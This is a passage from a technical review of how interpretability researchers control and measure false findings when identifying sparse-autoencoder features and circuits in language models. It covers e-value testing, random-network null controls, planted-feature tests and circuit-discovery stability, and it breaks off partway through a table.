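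Two other results are less impressive than they look. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute value of W among the rest, and Enkhbayar considers a ratio of 2 to 3 meaningful. But the procedure selects features for their high W, so even taking the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading, but chance alone produces large negative values among useless features, and the procedure relies on those values to set its threshold.

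Even with perfect copies, controlling the FDR would not limit the share of false findings in this one list. Creating the copies also involves random numbers, and Enkhbayar used only one seed, so it is unclear how much the list would change with another.

Finally, the label describes the review, not the model's behaviour. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a feature can be associated with the task without being causally important, but elsewhere calls the selected features "genuine".

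### Allowing a fixed number of false findings

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) controls the k-FWER, the probability of reporting k or more false findings. When k = 1, this is the family-wise error rate. A larger k allows a longer list of findings.

Carlson analyzed 1,033 survey answers from people who had seen one of two versions of a tweet. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B turned each answer into a list of active features, and 12,005 features were active at least once. Carlson then tested whether each feature was active more often in one group's answers than in the other's.

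To set the cutoff, Carlson randomly reweighted the data 10,000 times in a way that removed any real difference but kept the correlations between features. The cutoff is the value that the kth-largest test statistic exceeded in only 5% of the reweightings. The kth-largest statistic gets smaller as k rises, so the cutoff falls too.

At k = 1 the method reported two features, with test statistics of 5.0 and 4.8. A Bonferroni correction, with a cutoff of about 4.6, would have reported the same two. At k = 5 the method reported 11 features. It guarantees that at most 5% of studies have five or more false findings, so up to four of these 11 could be false without breaking the guarantee. This limit is more useful than an average to someone with a single list.

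The guarantee is asymptotic and holds only for small, fixed k. For n texts and p features, the proof requires k⁸ × log⁵(pn) / n to approach zero, up to a constant. In this study, that expression is about 1,100 at k = 1 and 440 million at k = 5. The bound is probably very loose, and the method may still work well, but the proof offers little assurance at this sample size.

Carlson uses the model as an instrument for comparing texts, so the test covers only association, not a feature's effect on the model's output.

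### How often an association survives ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often features selected by association also have the expected effect. The study trained SAEs on four layers from two Pythia models. It matched each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the feature if that token was over-represented more than fourfold. This rule rejected all 16 artificial useless features used to test it.

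The study then ablated the most strongly associated features on separate text. It counted a feature as supported if ablation harmed predictions of the feature's own token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features in the final comparison, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The 45% figure varied by layer, from 24% to 58% across the four layers.

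Association was therefore informative, but 55% of the selected features lacked causal support. The false discovery rate could be lower than 55%, because some effects may have been too small to detect and other features may have compensated for the one removed.

Controlling the FDR for association doesn't identify the best features to intervene on. Guo and colleagues also started from lists with FDR control, which they made by applying Benjamini-Hochberg to their importance scores, and then steered with the listed features at realistic strengths. The feature with the highest importance statistic had the largest effect in only 3 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 16 for the feature with the largest gradient-based estimate.

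### E-values and the e-BH rule

Researchers can instead apply error control to the interventions themselves. E-values suit this because researchers can update them after each new prompt. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against that hypothesis. Under the null, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20.

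A researcher can build an e-value by betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null is that ablating a feature lowers the model's score for the right answer on at most half of all prompt pairs. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever ablation lowers the score, and by 0.5 otherwise. Under the null, the stake does not grow on average. If ablation lowers the score on 80 of 100 pairs, the stake becomes 1.5^80 × 0.5^20, or about 117 million.

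The e-BH procedure, from Wang and Ramdas (2022), applies the idea of Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, give the rule for K candidates:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the kth largest with K/(qk).
3. Find the largest k at which the e-value reaches this threshold, and report the top k candidates.

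The table gives the thresholds at q = 0.05. The last column shows roughly how many prompt pairs the bet above needs to reach each threshold if ablation lowers the score on 80% of pairs.

| Candidates | Findings | E-value each finding needs | Approximate prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 6 | 297 | 31 |
| 89 | 1 | 1,780 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 million | 91 |

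The thresholds rise steeply, but a successful bet grows exponentially with the number of pairs, so one finding among a million takes only about three times as many pairs as six findings among 89. Features with weaker or less consistent effects need many more. This bet would usually lose money on a feature whose ablation lowers the score on 60% of pairs, so the researcher would have to bet smaller amounts.

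E-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between candidates, which ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg does not guarantee. It also has no minimum list length, so it can report a single feature. However, it has less power. For 80 successes in 100 trials, an ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of about 1 in 1.8 billion, which is roughly 15 times as strong as an e-value of 117 million.

### Six features where knockoffs found none

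*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applied this approach to SAE features in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Khera built an e-value for each feature from paired runs with and without ablation, then ran e-BH on the e-values. At q = 0.05, the procedure reported six of 89 candidates. Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit reported none on the same data.

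The minimum list length alone could explain this difference. Knockoff+ can report a list of six only when q is at least 1/6, so if just six of the 89 features matter, it would almost always return an empty list at the usual levels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well knockoffs detect features when there are many to find. The Gaussian copies may also have contributed, as may the difference in what is tested, since knockoffs test association and Khera's e-values test the effects of ablation.

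Khera's evidence that the six features are real is encouraging but limited. In a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure reported no false features in 10 runs, which is consistent with FDR control but suggests that the procedure is conservative. Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. But such interpretations often come from the text that activates a feature, in which case they are not independent evidence of its effect.

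The FDR guarantee also requires the researcher to choose the candidates without using the test prompts. Otherwise, the selection bias that affects HIMA's p-values would affect the e-values too. As Guo and colleagues note, validation by ablation doesn't test other interventions, so a feature that passes may still be a poor choice for steering. Passing also doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter, unless the null hypothesis includes a minimum effect.

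### When stopping early is safe

Researchers can monitor e-values and stop whenever they like, provided that each candidate's e-value remains valid under the stopping rule. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this condition can fail when there are many candidates. An e-value built for one feature allows for stopping decisions based on that feature's results, but someone running e-BH decides when to stop by looking at all the features, and the other features' results can help predict this one's future results.

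Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two series of coin tosses. The second series always shows the next toss of the first. A gambler bets on heads in the first series, multiplying the stake by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. After one toss, the gambler checks the second series and continues only if the next toss will be heads. The four equally likely outcomes leave stakes of 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the final stake is no longer an e-value even though the coin is fair.

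In the worst case, this kind of leak can multiply the FDR by the same factor as in the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, about 14.4 for a million candidates.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if each new round of results depends on the past only through inputs already known when the round begins. Results within a round can be correlated in any way. A search inside a model meets this condition if the researcher draws a fresh prompt pair at random, tests every candidate on it, and only then decides whether to continue. The condition can fail if the researcher tests candidates on a shared list of prompt pairs at different speeds. For example, if feature A has been tested on 200 pairs and a similar feature B on only the first 100, A's results on the second 100 help predict B's results on those same pairs.

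If the condition fails, the researcher can adjust each e-value by taking the square root of its highest value so far and then subtracting 1. The adjusted value is valid whatever other information the researcher uses. But in Khera's setting, a feature's unadjusted e-value would then have to reach about 89,000 instead of 297, which takes roughly twice as many prompt pairs.

Lin and colleagues use the results so far to choose which candidate to test next. Their method favours candidates whose e-values are growing fast, but uses random draws so it keeps testing the others. It stops testing a candidate once e-BH has reported it, so later data never remove a finding from the list. The FDR guarantee holds at any stopping time.

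This could save a lot of computation in a search where most features do nothing. But the method starts by testing every candidate once, so a search through a million features would still need at least a million interventions. Lin and colleagues tested it on joke ratings and watermarked text, not on model components.

### Certifying a whole circuit

Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, uses betting to put a confidence interval around an average effect. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler bets that the true average is different. The interval excludes a value once the gambler betting against it has multiplied the starting stake by 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of error. The researcher can check the interval after every prompt and stop once it supports the claim.

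The earlier 13-head example in GPT-2 small comes from this framework. The table adds four smaller circuits and a comparison with Hoeffding's method, a simpler alternative that ignores how much the results vary. Recovery is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit's normal activations restore. Asiaee stopped at 2,000 prompt pairs.

| Circuit | Average recovery | Pairs to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Pairs to certify 90%, betting | Pairs to certify 95%, betting |
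|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 95.9% | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 97.0% | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 97.1% | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Certifying a circuit by betting takes little computation, but the certificate applies to the circuit as a whole. Three heads recover almost as much as 13, so a 13-head circuit could contain several heads that contribute nothing and still pass easily. The method controls the probability of a false claim about total recovery, but not the share of heads wrongly included in the circuit.

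For scans of many components, Asiaee recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates alongside Bonferroni-corrected intervals. Other options are to drop clearly poor candidates early or to use an FDR method that permits early stopping. Asiaee proposes FDR control with e-values as the next step, because Bonferroni loses the most power in large scans. The experiments evaluate circuits and reduced networks that other methods had already produced, so they don't show how well these corrections work in a search.

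Asiaee also states that the framework certifies an estimate for a chosen measure and set of interventions. It cannot establish that the measure captures the mechanism of interest.

### Testing whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges

An earlier set of tests did examine the members of a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three ideals:

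- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit matters.

The minimality test added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of these paths. An edge of the original circuit counts as necessary only if removing it has a larger effect than removing at least 90% of the random edges. The test used a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

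| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into a model by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming Mary or John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no significant violation, and with too little data even a poor circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a violation.

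The Bonferroni correction makes this worse for minimality. The null hypothesis is that an edge matters, so a stricter cutoff makes it harder to call the edge unnecessary. The correction protects necessary edges from removal, but it also lets more unnecessary ones stay. The cutoff gets stricter as the circuit grows, so unnecessary edges are easier to miss in larger circuits.

Despite this leniency, the test found unnecessary edges in both GPT-2 small circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the names circuit and about 50% from the years circuit with little effect on their faithfulness. Some of these edges may be backups rather than false findings.

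In a more flexible test, however, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. A circuit can therefore be far better than chance even when half of its edges are unnecessary.

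## How can the real share of false findings be measured?

A target such as q = 0.1 describes what a procedure achieves if its assumptions hold. To check whether the procedure meets the target, researchers need cases where they know which findings are false. They can run the search where there is nothing to find, or plant a mechanism and measure how much of it the search recovers. In an ordinary trained model, where nobody knows which findings are false, they can compare the reported features with matched controls.

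### Searching where there is nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* compares the scans taken during the photographs with those taken at rest. At a cutoff of 0.001, with no correction for the number of tests, a cluster of voxels (small blocks of the image) in the salmon's brain cavity appeared to respond. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass this cutoff by chance. After a Benjamini-Hochberg or family-wise correction, none of the salmon's voxels passed, even with the permitted error rate raised to 0.25.

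When there is nothing to find, as in a shuffled dataset, every finding is false. The false discovery proportion is then 1 if the search reports anything and 0 if it doesn't, so the FDR is the probability that the search reports anything. A procedure meant to keep the FDR at or below q = 0.05 is failing if it reports features in 20 of 100 shuffled datasets.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. According to the paper, these weak correlations probably wouldn't survive a correction for multiple tests. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted the sentiment better than chance. The probe probably worked because a random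 network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains. A correction for multiple tests wouldn't remove that association, because it is real.

The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with randomised copies of it. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, but a Bonferroni correction for a million features would require about 20 million. This test therefore suits a single claim about a probe or a circuit better than a search through individual features.

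Researchers can also randomise less than the whole network. Each option in the table rules out a different explanation for a finding.

| Change | What a finding that survives cannot depend on |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Any real link between the activations and the labels |
| Randomise all the weights | Anything the model learned |
| Randomise one block of layers | Anything that block learned |
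| Rotate the activations at one layer | The particular directions the model uses there |
| Use a partly trained copy | Anything the model learned later |

### SAE features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote an explanation of the text that activated the feature, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples would also activate it.

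In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. The scores for this control were close to chance.

The randomised copies probably scored well because they still treat each token consistently. One of their features activated on the word "small" and another on "tasks". An explanation of such a feature can be accurate without showing that the model learned the concept during training.

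Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from randomised models, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features of the trained models were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find something meaningful in trained models, and don't rule out that they do.

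Model size also mattered. An earlier study of one-layer models had found that explanation scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised networks among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Validating the score on a small model would therefore not have justified trusting it on a larger one.

### Random dictionaries for a trained model

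Researchers can also train a partly random SAE on a trained model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The table compares this last version with ordinary SAEs.

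| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions were less random than described, because the SAE could still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. By comparison, among 73,728 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given concept would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

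With completely fixed directions, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. But in one comparison, predicting a concept from a single feature was 0.70 accurate, the same as with an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, so a good score for the best feature is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own representation of the concept.

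These comparisons show that the usual scores don't measure the share of false features in a dictionary, because two dictionaries can have the same average score for different reasons.

### Planting features and counting what comes back

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active in each example. They trained SAEs on these activations with 3,200 features and the correct average number active, which is more information than anyone has about a real model.

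When the planted features were equally common, an SAE design called TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per example, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions with a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were active in 6% of examples and others in only a few per million. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common, so a feature for a rare behaviour would probably have been missed.

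Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations can only be harder than planted data because their features are correlated. This is plausible for the designs that failed, but TopK's results show how much a planted test depends on its assumptions. TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the feature frequencies changed, and nobody knows the true frequencies in a language model. So failing an easy planted task is a good reason to doubt a design, but passing one may depend on a detail that natural mechanisms don't share.

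The recovery rate also measures missed features, not false ones. To measure the FDR, a researcher would count the reported features that match no planted feature, divide by the number reported, and average over many repetitions. If the average over 100 runs were 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, its standard error would be 0.01, and a claimed FDR of 0.1 would be clearly too low.

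A small number of runs can't establish the real share of false findings. Khera's e-BH procedure reported no false features in 10 runs of a synthetic task, but at 95% confidence, that result is compatible with false findings in up to 26% of runs. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a false finding.

### Did 77% of matched features fail?

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether a planted feature that an SAE appears to recover also has the expected effect. The experiment used a toy model that had to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The model represented 22 and dropped the other ten.

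Bal matched each of the 22 planted features with the SAE feature whose direction was most similar. A match passed if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each planted feature on its own and ablated the matching SAE feature. Bal called an SAE feature causally inert if it never activated in 500 examples, because ablating it could not change anything.

According to the abstract, up to 77% of features that passed the geometric match in a poor SAE were inert. The detailed results contradict this. The 77% is 17 of the 22 nearest matches, and those 22 include matches that failed the geometric test. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing, with a similarity of 0.92. In SAEs with this setting, only 11% of the 22 passed on average, or two to three features, so 17 inert features could not all have passed.

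Bal later retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, which gives a clearer answer.

| SAE | Features that passed the match | Inert features among them |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

The "poor" SAE passed far more matches the second time, so even the revised percentage describes one particular training run.

All five inert features had the same cause. The toy model sometimes stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for that line. Because SAE activations can't be negative, the SAE feature activated for one member of the pair and never for the other. The matching ignored sign, so the SAE feature counted as a successful match for both. Requiring the directions to agree in sign would have excluded all five failures without a causal test.

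An inert feature can still be useful for steering, even if it is useless for monitoring. When Bal forced one of the shared SAE features to a negative value, the planted feature that had never activated it rose strongly and the others changed little.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Nobody knows the true directions of these concepts, so Bal estimated them from differences in average activation and lowered the required similarity to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matches was inert (14%, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to 58%). With so few matches, the result doesn't show whether the toy model's rates hold for GPT-2, let alone for a much larger model.

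One SAE feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The feature might respond to something the prompts for these concepts share, or the estimated concept directions might be poor. A planted test, in which the researcher knows the correct match, would show which explanation is right.

### Comparing features with matched controls

Matched controls don't require a known truth, so researchers can use them on natural features. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported 45% of selected features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

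The study's selection rule had also rejected all 16 artificial useless features, but this check was too easy. There were four for each of four layers: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. None had a token over-represented more than 1.2-fold, far below the fourfold threshold for selection, whereas the real features behind the noisy copies reached 137-fold to 187-fold. The paper concludes that this set of controls "tests little". Even if the controls had been harder, with only 16 of them the rule could still pass up to 17% of such features, at 95% confidence.

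The matched controls were a stricter test. For each selected feature, the study chose three others in the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with different tokens. It then measured how ablating these controls affected the selected feature's token. The controls would have passed too if ablating any active feature were enough, so their low pass rate is good evidence that the selected features had effects specific to their own tokens.

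Turning the 45% into a share of false findings also requires the power of the ablation test:

share supported = real share × power + false share × pass rate of useless features

The study estimated the test's power, the share of real features it detects, by ablating directions that should strongly affect the token according to the gradient. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. It supported 40% of the selected features in that model and none of the matched controls. If the test also detected 90% of real features, 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%, of the selected features would be real and 56% would be false. But the selected features may have weaker effects than the directions used to estimate power. If the test detected only 60% of real features, the false share would be 33%.

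Other choices change the result too:

- **Rare tokens:** Of the 600 selected features, 191 had tokens that were too rare in the test text. Counting them as failures lowers the supported share from 45% to 31%. Of these, 118 were associated with the "send" in "Townsend", a name from a single article.
- **Another intervention:** Adding a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65%, and at least one of the two interventions supported 70%. The study had no matched controls for adding features, so some of the extra support may be false.
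- **Changes to the analysis:** The researchers fixed their plan in advance but revised it after seeing the first results. The first version supported 46% of selected features and 7% of controls, so the revisions hardly affected the main figure.

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the rate for controls, but the range is too wide to give a precise false discovery rate. All the features came from models with at most 410 million parameters, and each claim concerned a single token, which is much easier to test than a claim about deception. Researchers could use the same design in a larger model, but they would have to measure the test's power again, because the share of gradient-based directions it detected ranged from 7% to 100% across the four layers of this study.

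## Do discovered circuits survive new prompts and different settings?

Researchers can check a circuit by repeating the search and comparing the results, even if they don't know which of the circuit's parts are false. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components, so two searches can return very different circuits. The differences may come from chance, from different settings, or from the model having more than one way to carry out the behaviour.

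### From scores to a circuit

Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tests edges by activation patching. This requires a corrupted version of each prompt, one without the information that produces the behaviour.

1. Start with the whole model and work back from the output, one edge at a time.
2. Replace the activation that the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
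3. If the output changes by less than a threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Report the edges that remain.

Every test needs its own forward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster, because it uses attribution patching to estimate the effects of all edges at once. A slower version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average taken at several points between the corrupted prompt and the original:

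EAP-IG score = change in the edge's activation × average gradient along the way

The researcher averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps a fixed number of edges with the largest absolute averages. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes another option, which is to search for the smallest set of edges that reaches a target score.

ACDC's result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose again that a model refuses if either of two components, A and B, is active. ACDC drops whichever it tests first, because the other still triggers the refusal, and then keeps the second. EAP scores each edge separately, so its top edges may not connect into a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that on a copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered at most 15% of the accuracy of Pythia models with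 160 million parameters or more, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered at least 79%. But *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found that EAP was better at identifying known circuits, and recommends using EAP to narrow the search before running ACDC.

Whichever algorithm researchers use, they have to make several other choices.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Which sentence templates to use, and which sample of prompts |
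| Corruption | Swap the names, use random names, or add noise |
| Ablation | Replace an edge's value with one from another prompt, an average, or zero |
| Metric | Difference in score between two answers, or change in the whole output distribution |
| Averaging | Mean or median over prompts |
| Threshold | Number of edges to keep, or smallest effect that counts |
| Random seed | Which prompts the program happens to draw |

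### The same search on new prompts

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the names task, matching a verb to its subject, and choosing a later year. In one experiment, they drew 100 bootstrap samples by randomly selecting from the original prompts, with repeats allowed.

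| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8 under bootstrap sampling.

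The order of the rows is surprising because a new dataset replaces every prompt, so it should change the circuit at least as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The gap may come from another difference between the experiments. For example, the paraphrasing test left out the verb task. The last column shows that many of the unstable circuits were poor to begin with.

Part of the instability comes from edges near the cutoff. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average, and the EAP estimate often varied by more than its average. With 100 prompts, an edge whose standard deviation equals its average has a standard error of 10% of the average. That is easily precise enough to show that the edge has an effect, but not to rank it among similar edges. If two edges have true scores of 0.050 and 0.048, each with a standard error of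 0.005, their order will be wrong in about 39% of samples.

Better scoring can help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) point out that EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, even where the activation is not changing. Suppose an edge's activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. EAP-IG scores the edge 1 × (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation on that stretch, which gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Across separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful.

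No scoring method can remove variation that exists in the model. Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them, which is hard to explain by noise. A circuit averaged over both groups therefore depends on how many prompts come from each, and a larger sample with the same mix would not show what happens with a third kind of sentence. Researchers need to specify in the estimand which templates the claim covers.

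Some circuits that are faithful on average score very poorly on individual prompts, but Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless. They measure faithfulness as the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's change, so the same error moves the ratio further from 1 when the full model's change is small. For example, a circuit that overshoots by 0.04 has a ratio of 1.05 when the changes are 0.84 and 0.80, but a ratio of 3 when they are 0.06 and 0.02.

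### The same prompts with different settings

Méloux and colleagues also compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the years task, two configurations produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, though each circuit's answers differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. On the names task, some circuits shared as few as one edge, but this is less informative because every circuit's answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

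*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. It covers 15,840 combinations of seven choices for the names task in GPT-2 small, with every option taken from published software. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance. For 8,279 of the combinations, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed rule turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

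The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it is in a sparse circuit in the late layers. The table shows how often two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements, and how much less often they would if one choice were held constant.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
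|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement therefore reflects differences in circuit size. These differences also affect Mahale's most striking figure, a median Jaccard index of 0.04. About 18% of the comparisons paired a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, and the index for such a pair can be at most 0.001, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

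The remaining 27.1% is still serious disagreement about where in the model the behaviour takes place. It also understates the problem for small circuits, because it includes circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which never differed on location. Among 10-edge circuits, 45% of pairs differed. The searches did find something, since random circuits of matching sizes differed more often, 38.2% of the time. But the study covers only one task in one small model, and the threshold rejected far more circuits under some metrics than others, so one metric accounts for 52% of the circuits instead of the planned 25%.

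### When the score favours the worse circuit

A researcher with several candidate circuits would normally choose the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this picks the circuit that best reproduces the model's answers. They ran four algorithms 30 times on each of four tasks in ordinary language models, then compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same algorithm and task. They used one set of 100 prompts to score faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. They used another 100 to measure how often the circuit gave the right answer, which for three of the tasks meant the model's own answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gives fewer right answers on the second set.

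The table gives the share of misranked pairs for three kinds of ablation in the faithfulness test. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

| Algorithm | Values from other prompts | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

For EAP-IG, switching the ablation from other prompts' values to average values raised the share of misranked pairs from 24.4% to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But in the misranked pairs, the favoured circuit was worse by an average of only 1.1 percentage points with other prompts' values and 1.5 with average values. With 100 test prompts, that is a difference of one or two answers, so many of these pairs were practically tied and chance could have decided their order. The test of behaviour also used other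 prompts' values throughout, so part of the increase may reflect a mismatch between the two ablations rather than a defect in average values.

Some reversals favoured much worse circuits. Geng and colleagues also made altered versions of published circuits by replacing some edges with others. On the years task, a faithfulness score based on zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it favoured was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

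Geng and colleagues blame the ablation, which gives the circuit's components inputs unlike those in the intact model. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored the model's own values on some edges outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and the corrections held on new prompts. But the search tried up to 50 sets of edges per pair, so the result would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

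### Different edges, one mechanism

Two circuits can have different edges and still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with five sets of words, four from different frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and one mixed. Three searches for each model and word set gave 75 circuits.

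To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Extra edges specialised for rare words should help much more with rare words than with common ones. The last column shows the accuracy gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on the condition where the edges were found.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain that carries over |
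|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
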